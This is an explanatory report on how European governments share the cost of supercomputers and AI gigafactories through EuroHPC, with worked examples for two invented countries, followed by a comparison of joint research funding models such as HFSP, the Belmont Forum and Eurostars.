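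Arvia and Belmark, the imaginary countries that wanted to spend €600 million on 10,000 accelerators, would do quite well under the high-end terms if their machine qualified, because the EU could pay half the cost, or €300 million. If the two kept their 60 to 40 split, Arvia would pay €180 million for 30 per cent of the hours, and Belmark would pay €120 million for 20 per cent, or about 17.5 million chip-hours a year. Researchers in both countries could also apply for the EU's half of the hours. EuroHPC would sign with the supplier and own the machine, so neither country could sell or move it. The host would still have to arrange for the states to pay their share, so it would have a serious problem if Belmark's parliament refused the money in the third year.

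The EU's hours are free for public-sector users, for companies' work on certain EU-funded research projects and, where appropriate, for small firms' own innovation. EuroHPC normally allocates them by peer review through open calls, and most users must share what they learn. Companies pay market prices for commercial work, which can take up to a fifth of the EU's hours, or a tenth of the machine if the EU paid for half. The EU can demand direct access in a health emergency or for its security and defence. The 2021 text limited ordinary use mainly to civilian applications, but ministers left out that wording when they rewrote the clause in 2026.

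### LUMI and JUPITER

LUMI is a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, which EuroHPC bought under an earlier regulation from 2018. It cost about €200 million. The EU paid half and Finland about a quarter, while Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland paid most of the remainder. EuroHPC distributes half of the access time through calls open to researchers across Europe. The countries in the consortium divide the other half according to their contributions, and each chooses its own users.

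A country that put €5 million into LUMI would get about 2.5 per cent of the machine. When their turn came, its researchers could run a calculation across thousands of chips, more than any €5 million machine would have. The country would also have guaranteed hours, whereas a PRACE member without a machine had to compete with everyone else for all of its hours.

Germany alone hosts the JUPITER supercomputer, at the Jülich research centre in the west of the country. It costs about €500 million, including several years of operation. EuroHPC pays half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia pay a quarter each. EuroHPC allocates half of the computing time to users from across Europe, and German bodies allocate the other half. JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each includes a processor of the same generation as the H100, so JUPITER provides very roughly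 24,000 H100-equivalents.

Germany did not have to negotiate the national half with nine other governments, but it had to find €250 million, which few European states would spend on one computer. A consortium lets small countries afford a large machine, but each of them has its own budget cycle and its own view of when to replace the hardware. The two models are much the same for researchers in a country that paid for neither machine, because they can apply only for EuroHPC's half of each.

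### Lending hours and linking national machines

PRACE's hosts offered time on machines they had bought themselves. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which also sets rules for AI gigafactories, adds a similar option to EuroHPC. A member state may now lend EuroHPC some of its own hours on a jointly funded supercomputer, AI factory or gigafactory. A signed arrangement between the two fixes the share and the period, and the hours become part of the EU's access time. The lent hours go mainly to start-ups and small firms for research or innovation. EuroHPC may also use the EU's hours, including borrowed ones, to give free access to European projects that develop advanced open AI models and win an EU-wide competition.

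A state can also have a national machine linked to the EuroHPC network even if EuroHPC paid nothing towards it. The machine must be at least as powerful as "any of the established EuroHPC supercomputers", though it is unclear whether matching the least powerful one is enough. If the machine qualifies and the state asks, EuroHPC awards it the EuroHPC AI and Compute Infrastructure Seal and federates it (connects it with the common machines). The state can choose whether to offer EuroHPC any computing time on it.

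States have little incentive to lend, because loans and access time on machines with the seal don't count towards the contributions they must make to match the EU's money. A finance ministry therefore sees only the cost. Lending makes most sense for a state with hours that its own users don't want, perhaps in the first months after a machine opens. But demand often rises everywhere at once, so states have few hours to spare when others need them most. Ministers seem to have expected this, since the regulation's preamble refers only to available time that the state hasn't already committed.

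The seal probably also appealed to some governments because they had to use their remaining money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund before a deadline. The 2026 regulation allowed them to transfer such money to EuroHPC by 31 August 2026 and treat the deadline as met, even though EuroHPC would spend it later on a computer in their own territory.

### Countries outside the EU

EuroHPC had 35 participating states, according to the European Commission's 2025 evaluation. Eight of them were outside the EU: Iceland, Israel, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, Serbia, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. A non-EU country can apply if it has an association agreement with Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, or with Digital Europe, which pays for digital infrastructure. It must also accept EuroHPC's statutes and explain how its national supercomputing or quantum strategy fits EuroHPC's aims.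 The Governing Board then decides whether to admit it.

EuroHPC members outside the EU can't host one of its supercomputers, but they can join a hosting consortium, pay part of the cost of a machine in an EU country and receive a share of its computing time, as Norway and Iceland do with LUMI. They can vote on an activity funded by an EU programme only if they take part in that programme. Only the EU and the states that contribute resources vote on how EuroHPC buys and runs its machines.

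The United Kingdom joined EuroHPC in 2024. It had joined Horizon Europe but not Digital Europe, so British organisations could compete for EuroHPC's Horizon Europe research grants but not for its Digital Europe grants. On the wording of the 2021 regulation, researchers can apply for the EU's hours on machines bought after 2020 if their country is associated with either programme. A British university can therefore ask for time on JUPITER, although the UK paid nothing directly towards it. To get guaranteed hours, the UK would have to pay into a hosting consortium.

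A country that belongs to neither programme depends on the Governing Board, which can grant access to users anywhere in the world if it considers this justified and in the EU's interests. Membership can also change during a supercomputer's life. Switzerland helped pay for LUMI but was not among the 35 states in the Commission's evaluation. A country in that position needs its computing hours written into the consortium's own agreement, because it can't rely on EuroHPC's general rules to protect them.

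### Results and delivery times

The states have roughly matched the EU's money so far. In EuroHPC's first budget period, from 2018 to 2020, the EU contributed up to €525 million and the participating states €538 million, according to the European Commission's evaluation. The Council of the European Union has since raised the cap on the EU's contribution for 2021 to 2027 from €3.08 billion to €4.12 billion, and the states must at least match it. Private members (industry associations and the firms and institutes that belong to them) had contributed only about €18.5 million in kind by the end of 2023. Under the 2021 regulation, they are expected to contribute at least €900 million, although the €18.5 million figure may leave out some contributions under the current programme.

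The Commission's evaluation of EuroHPC, which draws on a study by outside consultants, is very favourable. The Commission credits EuroHPC with raising the EU's computing power almost sixteenfold since 2017 and lifting its share of world supercomputing capacity from 12 to 20.8 per cent. But both figures cover all the EU's machines in the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, including those that states bought alone. Together, the figures also imply that the ranking's total capacity grew about ninefold, so much of the EU's increase would probably have happened without EuroHPC. The rise in the EU's share is better evidence of EuroHPC's effect, though the TOP500 omits many AI companies' clusters because their owners don't submit results.

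These measures cover what EuroHPC bought, not how fully researchers used it or what they discovered. The evaluation does report progress in helping new users. Thirty-three national centres now advise companies, researchers and public bodies on supercomputing, whereas most EU countries previously had nowhere for small firms to get such help. But small firms' share of participants in EuroHPC's research projects fell from 14.3 to 10.2 per cent between the EU's last two research programmes, although the total amount they received rose from €2.4 million to €10.9 million.

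Joint purchases have taken about three years from the choice of host to the opening of the machine. EuroHPC chose Kajaani in June 2019, and LUMI opened in June 2022. It chose Jülich in June 2022, signed the main contract for JUPITER in October 2023 and inaugurated the machine in September 2025. By then Nvidia was selling chips a generation newer than JUPITER's. Alice Recoque, which will be EuroHPC's second exascale system and is hosted by France, is taking longer. EuroHPC signed the hosting agreement in June 2024 and opened the tender that September, but does not expect the machine until 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

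A three-year wait matters more for AI, where a model can be out of date within a year, than for climate models, which scientists run for decades. The machines also fall quickly in the speed rankings. LUMI, Italy's Leonardo and Spain's MareNostrum 5 were all among the world's ten fastest at the time of the Commission's evaluation. In November 2026 JUPITER ranked fifth and was the only machine EuroHPC's announcement named in the top ten.

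## Buying computing time in advance: the EU's AI gigafactories

EuroHPC owns JUPITER, but it will own no part of the EU's AI gigafactories. Under the tender it opened on 30 July 2026, private consortia will finance, build and run up to seven of them. EuroHPC and the participating states will promise in advance to buy some of the computing time. A full gigafactory must have at least three to four times JUPITER's capacity of roughly 24,000 H100-equivalents.

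An off-take commitment is a promise to buy part of a facility's output before the facility exists. Developers of power stations have long used such promises to show banks that they have a reliable customer. The gigafactory tender uses the same arrangement for compute, with several governments as the customer.

### From the regulation to a contract

The legal basis is Article 12b, which the Council of the European Union added to the EuroHPC regulation in January 2026. The EU may contribute up to 17 per cent of the capital expenditure on a gigafactory's computing infrastructure. One or more participating states must at least match what the EU pays, and the consortium covers the rest of the investment and all the running costs.

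Under Article 12b, EuroHPC could instead have helped pay for the equipment and owned the corresponding part of it for at least five years. Before the call, EuroHPC told bidders that each consortium could choose between this and a guaranteed purchase of access time, but the tender it published offers only the purchase.

Eighteen member states have signed the joint procurement agreement with EuroHPC, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. They include Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, but not Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Romania or Slovenia. Under the agreement, EuroHPC acts as the signatories' agent. It publishes the call, organises the evaluation, and signs and manages the contracts in their names, so a consortium deals with one buyer even if several governments are paying.

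A signatory state's pledge takes effect only if EuroHPC selects a facility in its territory. Otherwise the state owes nothing, though it may still buy time from a winner elsewhere on the terms EuroHPC has agreed. With at most seven winners, more than half of the eighteen states could host nothing, unless some facilities span borders. The states therefore mainly share the procedure, and apart from the EU's own contribution, the scheme moves little money between countries.

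Each state also had to choose one of the tender's two parts, or lots. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, lists Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland among the states in lot 1, which is for medium-sized facilities. A pledge is only indicative when the call opens and becomes binding six weeks before bids are due, according to EuroHPC JU's non-binding slides for bidders, *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026).

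Independent experts and a financial institution assess the bids, and EuroHPC's Governing Board makes the award. EuroHPC has told bidders that member states will have no role in evaluation or selection, although they are represented on the Board. Excluding them makes sense because Spain will be on both sides of the contract if the Spanish consortium wins. The consortium's members include the Spanish government and the regional government of Catalonia, alongside Banco Santander, Telefónica and others, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026).

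Each winning consortium signs two contracts at the same time. A framework contract sets the general terms and the standard of service for six and a half years, and a first specific contract fixes the services and the price. The consortium then has up to 18 months to get the facility working. Once the facility passes a technical audit, the public buyers pay in instalments over five years. Later specific contracts will cover any expansion, as well as purchases by states that don't host a gigafactory.

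### Two sizes and two phases

Both lots start with a smaller facility and expand it later. The sums and sizes below come from the tender specifications, except the last row, which follows from the 17 per cent cap.

| Per facility | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of winners | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size in phase 1, in H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size in phase 2, in H100-equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 |
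| EU money in phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money in phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Computing capital expenditure needed to draw all the EU money | about €2.9 billion | about €5.9 billion |

At their minimum sizes, the seven together would have 220,000 H100-equivalents in the first phase and 600,000 in the second, about 25 times JUPITER's capacity.

A consortium may not receive the EU's maximum payment. To draw the full €1 billion in lot 2, it has to spend about €5.9 billion (€1 billion divided by 0.17) on computing infrastructure. EuroHPC JU estimates that developing, deploying and operating a gigafactory costs at least €4–5 billion in total. A €5 billion lot 2 facility would therefore fall short of the maximum even if all the money went on computing infrastructure.

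In practice, much of a facility's cost would not count towards the 17 per cent. Processors, memory, storage, fast networks, racks, software, and the cooling and power systems dedicated to the racks all count, but the building and general utilities don't. Suppose eligible equipment makes up 65 per cent of the total, about the same proportion as servers and networking in Alphabet's recent technical spending. A lot 1 consortium with a €4.5 billion facility would then have about €2.9 billion of eligible equipment and could draw almost its full €500 million. A lot 2 consortium with a €5 billion facility would get about €550 million and would need a €9 billion facility to get the whole €1 billion.

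The maximum for the second phase looks especially hard to reach. In lot 2, a consortium must spend about €1.2 billion on equipment to draw the first €200 million, or roughly €29,000 for each of its 40,000 H100-equivalents. To draw the next €800 million, it must spend another €4.7 billion, or €78,000 for each of the 60,000 it has to add. The corresponding amounts per H100-equivalent in lot 1 are about €24,000 and €47,000. Capacity usually gets cheaper with each generation of chips, so a consortium that adds only the minimum will probably qualify for much less than the maximum. The EU and the states would spend the full €10 billion only if the consortia built well beyond what the tender requires.

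### How many hours the money buys

Arvia and Belmark, the imaginary neighbours that wanted to share a computer 60 to 40, could jointly support a lot 2 facility in Arvia. The tender lets two states combine their contributions to match the EU's, and its example is €120 million plus €80 million. Article 12b gives each payer access time in proportion to its payment, so if the EU pays €200 million, Arvia €120 million and Belmark €80 million, they split the publicly bought time 50/30/20.

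The EU's share of the computing time depends on the price per chip-hour. In a hypothetical case, the consortium installs 40,000 H100-equivalents for €1.2 billion. Seventeen per cent of that is €204 million, so the EU can pay its full €200 million. The machine supplies about 1.75 billion chip-hours if it runs continuously for five years. If the consortium needed to recover only the equipment cost, it could charge about €0.68 per chip-hour, and the EU would get about 17 per cent of the hours.

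But the consortium must also recover what it spends on the building, electricity, staff and interest, and its investors want a profit. If these come to another €1.2 billion over the five years, it has to charge about €1.37 an hour. At that price, the EU gets 146 million chip-hours, Arvia 88 million and Belmark 58 million. Together the three get a sixth of the machine's capacity, although they have paid a third of what the computers cost. The EU's €200 million is 17 per cent of the value of the computers but buys only 8 per cent of the hours. If the consortium also expects to leave a fifth of its capacity unsold, the price rises to €1.71 and the EU's share falls below 7 per cent.

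The consortium also has to wait for its money. If investors want a return of 8 per cent a year, €200 million paid in five year-end instalments is worth only about €160 million on the day the facility opens. EuroHPC JU had planned to compensate for this by adding the project's cost of capital to the total it paid. The published tender instead appears to cap the purchase cost itself at 17 per cent of the computing capital expenditure, so the consortium would have to absorb the cost of waiting or build it into its prices.

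Paying for equipment would probably have bought more computing hours per euro. As Article 12b is worded, EuroHPC could have expected about 17 per cent of the capacity for 17 per cent of the equipment's cost, with the consortium paying for electricity and staff. But EuroHPC would have paid before the machine worked, and would have owned part of it as it became outdated. Under the access-time model, public buyers pay nothing if they never get a working facility.

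The public buyers are also paying for more than bare chips. In lot 1, the first contract splits their computing time equally between platforms on which developers build and train models and ready-to-use services, such as access to a finished model that translates documents. In lot 2, the split is 60 to 40. The ready-to-use services suit town halls and small firms that have no AI specialists, but a researcher who only wants to train a model doesn't need them.

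Hours spread over five years may also be of little use for training a very large model. The EU's 146 million chip-hours average about 29 million a year, and a single 60-day run on 20,000 H100-equivalents would use nearly all of a year's share. The consortium has to supply such a large block only "on a best-efforts basis", because it schedules public work alongside its commercial customers' work. A government that wants to train a frontier model would need a stronger promise.

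Bidders must quote prices for the whole contract, and a consortium can't charge more per unit of performance in the second phase than in its original bid. This protects the public buyers if compute becomes scarcer. But if new chips make compute cheaper, the buyers could be paying more than the market price by the fifth year, unless the consortium gives them a large discount at the start. EuroHPC expects such a discount in return for the guaranteed income, and price counts in the ranking of bids.

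The guarantee is most useful to the consortium when it borrows. In the example, the EU, Arvia and Belmark together pay €80 million a year. If the consortium could use all of this to repay a five-year loan at 8 per cent, it could borrow about €320 million, a little over a quarter of the cost of the computers. It would have to raise the rest from investors and from lenders who expect other customers to come.

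### Facilities in more than one country

A gigafactory can also have sites in several member states, with one site in each. One consortium must run them all, and at least one site must eventually reach 75,000 H100-equivalents. The smaller sites can provide backup, take on part of the workload or offer specialised processors.

When only one site is of full size, the EU divides its money between the sites in proportion to the number of chips at each. A lot 2 bid with 40,000 chips in one country and 10,000 in another would receive €160 million of the EU's €200 million at the first site and €40 million at the second.

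The telecoms company Telia has formed a consortium of this type with Nokia, the British cloud company Nscale and two other firms. It plans to connect sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. The consortium argues that four locations give it more sources of clean power and make it less dependent on any one site. Such bids also have a political advantage, because each of the four parliaments can fund a site in its own country. But a large training run works best with all its chips in one place, so a country that hosts a small site pays mainly for capacity to run trained models and for a connection to the large site.

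### Chips and control

Article 12b also allows EuroHPC to set up framework contracts for advanced AI processors and other scarce components, which the consortia may use for their own orders. This is the closest the scheme comes to a pooled order for chips. It could spare seven consortia from negotiating separately, and an agreed place in the delivery queue could matter more to them than a discount. But they don't have to order through EuroHPC, so it can't promise a supplier a definite quantity unless the consortia commit first.

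The European Commission has separately signed letters of intent with three American chip companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to follow up on the EU's trade deal with the United States. The letters are meant to give consortia "seamless access to necessary hardware", according to the announcement reposted by CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain. A letter of intent normally records what the parties hope to do and doesn't oblige the supplier to deliver. That makes it much weaker than the priority clauses in the UK's vaccine contracts, and it offers little protection if the US government restricts exports. Having three possible suppliers helps, and the consortia may also buy from other companies in Europe and like-minded countries.

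The scheme is meant to make Europe more independent, but critics point out that it will still run mainly on American processors (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). The tender encourages bidders to add European chips in the second phase, but only if the bidders consider them competitive. It is stricter about software. EuroHPC expects each facility to be running a European-controlled set of cloud and AI programs within four years of opening.

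The ownership rules are strictest for the coordinator, the company that leads the consortium. It must be incorporated in the EU and controlled by EU entities or nationals of member states. EuroHPC considers more than majority ownership when it judges control. A foreign investor with a veto, a special share, decisive influence on the board or enough financial leverage could disqualify a company that is incorporated and mostly owned in the EU.

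Other members can include companies from any country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, or from countries with certain digital or semiconductor partnerships with the EU. An American or Japanese company can therefore invest in a gigafactory or supply it, but can't lead the consortium. All the sites must be in the EU, under the law of a member state.

The public buyers own no part of the facility, but they have some of an owner's powers through a public governance body made up of the Commission and the states that pay for the facility. The consortium needs this body's approval before it transfers control of the facility, moves critical assets out of the EU, significantly changes the facility's purpose or agrees sensitive access deals with organisations from outside the EU.

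In March 2026, before the call, a group of national AI associations asked for safeguards on who could join a consortium and for priority for European users (KI Bundesverband, *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process*, 2026). The final rules do more to meet the first demand than the second, since the consortia can sell most of their capacity to customers from a long list of countries.

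### Who will buy the rest

In the invented example, the public buyers take a sixth of the capacity, and the consortium has to sell the rest. *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, a Fakti.bg article relaying a report by another outlet, Reporter, cites three anonymous participants in the application process who said the industry was becoming sceptical of the business model. Anonymous industry experts interviewed by Reporter said the main concern was demand, because very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. TelecomTV reports that Deutsche Telekom was also wary of the economics while considering a joint bid.

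When the Commission asked for expressions of interest in 2025, it expected four or five participants and received 77 projects for 60 locations, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, quoted in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). Supporters can point to this response, but expressing interest is easy, and the projects came from companies and governments that wanted to build gigafactories, so their number is weak evidence of how many customers would rent from them.

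Agreements with customers are better evidence. České Radiokomunikace, a Czech company preparing a bid, has signed agreements with Spain's Multiverse Computing and Germany's Polarise, which together want tens of megawatts of capacity, according to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*. A lot 1 facility must eventually support computers that draw 120 megawatts, so these two customers could take a substantial part of that capacity. The tender requires bidders to show such commitments, though these can be letters of intent or memoranda rather than firm contracts.

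Some of the industry's other complaints are weaker. The experts in the Fakti.bg report object to an equal split between training models and using them, because they estimate that only about 30 per cent of current demand is for training. But the tender's equal split applies only to the time the public buyers purchase in lot 1, and they can change it in later contracts. The report also says that public money would pay only for the chips, but EuroHPC's list of eligible equipment is much longer. The industry's broader complaint that the public side will pay much less than the advertised 34 per cent is fair. In the invented example, €400 million of public money is a third of the cost of the computers but only 17 per cent of the total cost over five years.

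Large American cloud companies may be the customers most able to fill a gigafactory. Open Future notes that owners of European data centres already lease much of their new capacity to Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, because these contracts bring a faster return. The gigafactory tender allows such companies to become major customers and keep control of the capacity they rent, and that capacity may then be exempt from the tender's general sovereignty conditions. Open Future sees a contradiction in a scheme that could depend on the companies whose dominance it is supposed to reduce.

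EuroHPC JU's tender includes some safeguards. A consortium that starts with a few big customers needs a dated plan for attracting more European ones. It must also screen the end users of the whole facility, including those who use it through an American cloud company. These measures deal better with security than with dependence. A big American tenant is useful to a government that mainly wants computing hours for its universities, because the tenant's rent helps keep the facility open. But if most of the capacity goes to such tenants, the EU will have helped to finance their expansion in Europe, which is hard to reconcile with the tender's aim of reducing long-term reliance on foreign technology.

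Bidders also worry that only €1 billion of the EU's planned €5 billion is firm, because the rest depends on the next EU budget. To be eligible, a consortium must present a binding plan to reach full size, but the EU has not committed to buying anything from the expanded facility. The tender reduces this risk by starting the twelve-month period for completing the expansion only when the money is available. EuroHPC can also then sign a new specific contract without a second tender. But a consortium must start with a site that has enough power for the full facility, even though it may never get the larger public contract.

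### Postponed deadlines

The Commission at one point aimed to select the gigafactories by the end of 2025, according to ECO. EuroHPC later planned to open the call in February 2026 but opened it at the end of July. It has since changed the deadline for bids several times.

| Announced | Lot 1 deadline | Lot 2 deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2026 | 12 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
| October 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
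| 5 November 2026 | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 (unchanged) |
| End of November 2026, in press reports | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

The dates of 5 November come from EuroHPC JU. On 24 November, its notice still gave 3 December for lot 2. The source for the final change is El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*, which reported in Spanish that bidders for lot 2 had received more time to prepare.

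Nobody had submitted a bid at the time of the October postponement, Infobae reported, citing the news agency Europa Press. This is weak evidence of failure, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and bidders for contracts of this size have little reason to submit early. The delay to lot 1 is more informative about joint procurement, because bidders in countries that were ready had to wait for the others. Virkkunen called the postponement very regrettable but said that member states had asked for it. Some still had to arrange their budgets and their parliaments had to decide, she explained, according to Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*. If the six-week rule still applies, the states in lot 1 have until 24 December to make their pledges binding.

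Bidders have to keep investors, sites and customers committed while they wait. Jan Kavalírek, who handles regulation for České Radiokomunikace's project, told Lupa.cz that another unexpected delay didn't look very professional. When EuroHPC set the new dates on 5 November, it also cancelled every draft and completed bid in its electronic system for technical reasons, so bidders in both lots had to enter them again.

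In a Lisbon interview in November, Virkkunen said she hoped the first projects could begin within a year. If the winners sign in mid-2027 and use all 18 months, their facilities will open around the end of 2028. The wait from selection to opening would be about half as long as for LUMI or JUPITER. But governments would get their first computing time almost four years after the Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025.

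## Ways of combining research money from several countries

When research funders from several countries hold a joint call, they often assess the proposals together, but each country pays only its own researchers. States divide the cost in the gigafactory tender in much the same way. Funders usually call this a virtual common pot, although the money stays in separate national pots. They can also pay into one fund, add a shared reserve to their national budgets, let one country's funder decide for both, pay to join another bloc's programme, or spend the income from a jointly owned endowment. The choice affects which projects go ahead, even with the same proposals and budgets.

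### Five proposals under three rules

Suppose countries A, B and C hold a joint call. A has 2 million to spend, and B and C have 1 million each. Every project pairs teams from two countries, and each team costs 0.5 million. A joint panel ranks five proposals.

| Rank | Teams from | Separate pots | Common pot | Separate pots with a top-up of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | funded | funded | funded |
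| 2 | A and B | funded | funded | funded |
| 3 | B and C | fails, B has no money left | funded | funded |
| 4 | A and B | fails, B has no money left | funded | funded |
| 5 | A and C | funded | fails, the pot is empty | funded |

With separate pots, B has spent its whole budget after the second project. Projects 3 and 4 both include a team from B, so they get no funding even though the panel preferred them to project 5. The funders support three projects, and 1 million is left over, half of it in A and half in C.

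A common pot of 4 million pays for the top four projects. B's teams receive 2 million although B pays in only 1 million, while A and C each pay in 0.5 million more than their teams receive.

In the last column, an outside body such as the EU adds 1 million, which the funders can use wherever a national budget runs short, so all five projects go ahead. The whole top-up goes to B's teams, but total research spending rises by 2 million because A and C can now spend the money they had left over.

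| Country | Pays in | Teams receive, separate pots | Teams receive, common pot | Teams receive, with top-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Teams in countries A and C get the same amount from a common pot as from separate pots, but the common pot also gives teams in B the half million that A and C would each otherwise have kept. A research ministry that would have to return unspent money at the end of the year may not mind much, but a finance ministry probably will.

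A common pot can also shrink. If A and C each cut their next contribution by the 0.5 million they lost, and the same proposals come in, the pot falls to 3 million and funds only the top three projects. C breaks even, but A pays 1.5 million and its teams receive only 1 million. If A then cuts its contribution to 1 million, the pot covers only two projects and C's teams receive nothing.

### A common pot: the Human Frontier Science Program

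A common pot requires a central unit to hold and distribute the money. The funders must accept a joint body's choices and be willing to pay researchers who are neither their nationals nor their residents, according to *Distribution and monitoring of funds* by ERA-LEARN, a support service for European research partnerships.

The Human Frontier Science Program (HFSP), which funds basic research in the life sciences, meets these conditions. The G7 countries established it at their 1987 summit in Venice, on the initiative of Japan's prime minister. It now has 17 members, including the European Commission, and has supported more than 9,000 researchers since 1990, according to the press release *Independent International Evaluation Confirms Human Frontier Science Program Drives High-Risk, High-Impact Discovery* (2026). The money it gives research institutions "does not carry a geographical tag",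 according to an HFSP brochure. Guidance for applicants from the South African university UCT lists grants of $300,000 a year for a team of two and $500,000 a year for a team of four, both for three years.

Members of the Human Frontier Science Program (HFSP) have to raise their contributions domestically. Two Japanese ministries pay through the country's medical research agency, AMED. Canada's research councils pay through a grant to HFSP's organisation in Strasbourg, according to the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database. The contributions have been very unequal. When Australia and South Korea agreed to join, HFSP had $53 million a year and Japan paid 60 per cent of it, according to Pincock's *Frontier of science expands*. Japan could hardly have recovered that through research grants. If every team had members from three countries and split its grant equally, a country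 with a member in every team would still get only a third of the money. A government in that position needs another reason to contribute, such as influence over the field or contacts for its scientists.

HFSP members get some privileges. Joining allowed Australian and South Korean researchers to initiate projects, Pincock notes. Researchers from any country may take part in HFSP's grants, but HFSP restricts applications from non-member countries, according to *Human Frontier Science Program*, a page from Switzerland's national research funder, SNSF. HFSP has also made a small concession to national return (the share of the money that flows back to each contributor). It reserves some additional awards, called Accelerator Grants, for researchers in seven member countries so that members benefit more equally, according to HFSP's *Research Grants Awarded to 117 of the Most Pioneering Scientists*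 (2026).

HFSP usually takes about 14 months from call to award approval. It usually publishes a call in January, invites selected teams to make a full application by October, and chooses the winners the following January, according to AMED's *Human Frontier Science Program (HFSP)*. The trustees approve the awards in March.

The consultancy Prognos and the research data company Digital Science evaluated HFSP by analysing 15,945 publications from 2008 to 2023 that acknowledged its support. More than a third were among the most cited 10 per cent in their fields worldwide, and patents cited about 17 per cent of all the publications. When the evaluators compared only basic science, patents cited 22.2 per cent of HFSP's publications, the highest share of any funder they assessed. But HFSP may have an advantage over more general funders on this measure because it specialises in life science, which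 is close to medicine, where companies patent a great deal.

Science-Metrix's earlier *Review of the Human Frontier Science Program*, which covered 2009 to 2018, made a more careful comparison, using two groups of papers. One was a random sample from the 22 subfields in which most HFSP papers appear. The other contained papers that cited at least two HFSP papers and so were probably about similar subjects. HFSP did better than most of the comparison funders at supporting outstanding interdisciplinary teams.

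Neither evaluation shows that the common pot caused these results. HFSP chooses unusually good applicants, and many of them would have written well-cited papers with a national grant. A stronger test would compare the winners with teams that narrowly missed a grant, or with similar teams that worked together on national money. According to the 2026 press release, the same results would be hard to achieve with national or bilateral funding alone. This is plausible for teams spread over several continents, but citation counts can't establish it.

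### Separate pots: the Belmont Forum

The Belmont Forum is a group of research funders that supports work on environmental change. Its members issue joint calls for proposals, which they evaluate together, but none has to pay researchers abroad, according to *Evaluation of the Belmont Forum* (Vermeer, Vignola-Gagné and colleagues, 2020). A member may do so if its own rules allow it, and this helps researchers from poorer countries take part. Members can choose which calls to join, but each call needs at least three of them.

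By 2020 the Belmont Forum had awarded more than €154 million to 136 projects, or 28 per cent of the full applications. The success rate ranged from 15 per cent in two calls in 2019 to 78 per cent in the first call, on coastal vulnerability. The 78 per cent is a little misleading, because only nine of the 61 groups that registered for that call submitted full applications, and seven of those won. The total has since grown to more than €302 million in commitments, and the average call is worth €12.6 million, according to the Forum's *Our Work*.

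The Forum's secretariat costs 4 to 5 per cent of what the calls distribute, whereas Technopolis, the consultancy that led the evaluation, considers 12 to 15 per cent not unusual for a programme this complex. The lower figure leaves out the members' own costs of selecting projects and administering grants, which they couldn't tell the evaluators. The secretariat was also understaffed, with a director, two full-time fellows on loan from the United States and a few people who worked for it one day a week.

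Separate payment also causes trouble for researchers. Each team has to satisfy its own country's funding rules, and if one funder pays late, the whole project may have to wait, as ERA-LEARN points out.

Vermeer and colleagues compared 371 publications from the Forum's 2012 to 2014 calls with other papers by the same researchers. Of the Forum papers, 73 per cent had authors from more than one country, against 50 per cent of the researchers' earlier papers and 59 per cent of the papers they published at about the same time without Forum support. About 40 per cent of the Forum papers were among the most cited tenth in their subfields, against 27 per cent of the earlier papers and 25 per cent of the parallel ones. Only 157 Forum papers were old enough to be included in the citation comparison.

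Comparing researchers with themselves is better than comparing them with the world average, because it removes most of the difference between strong and weak scientists. But it doesn't remove the difference between projects, and researchers may have sent the Forum their best ideas. The rate of international authorship is also high partly because every proposal must have partners from at least three countries. Papers on the same subjects that acknowledged the European Research Council, which doesn't require foreign partners, had a higher rate of 80 per cent.

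Two thirds of the researchers who answered a survey said their collaboration would have been unlikely to start without the Forum. They had received its money, so they weren't neutral, but their answers are still some evidence about whether the Forum led to new collaborations. The evaluators warn that their evidence isn't enough to attribute progress on environmental change to the Forum alone. They also didn't compare funded projects with rejected ones, so they couldn't separate the effect of joint funding from the effect of having more money.

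### What separate pots cost

The best causal evidence comes from Eurostars, a programme that had the same problem as country B. It supported small and medium-sized firms that did research, and 33 countries took part. Its total budget between 2008 and 2013 was €472 million, a quarter of which came from the European Commission (Hünermund and Licht, 2016, *Joint programming in European science and technology policy*). A central body ranked the projects, but each country paid only its own firms.

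In the invented example, project 5 got its grant and project 3 didn't because B had run out of money, regardless of either project's quality. The same thing happened to real firms in Eurostars, so economists could compare firms whose projects had similar scores but some of which got no grant because a national budget was empty. Hünermund and Czarnitzki (2019), in *Estimating the causal effect of R&D subsidies in a pan-European program*, used this comparison to measure the effect of the grants. They found no average effect on jobs or sales, but the grants did help firms with high-quality projects, some of which went unfunded because a national budget had run out. They estimate that a common pot would have led to 53 per cent more jobs and 48 per cent higher sales.

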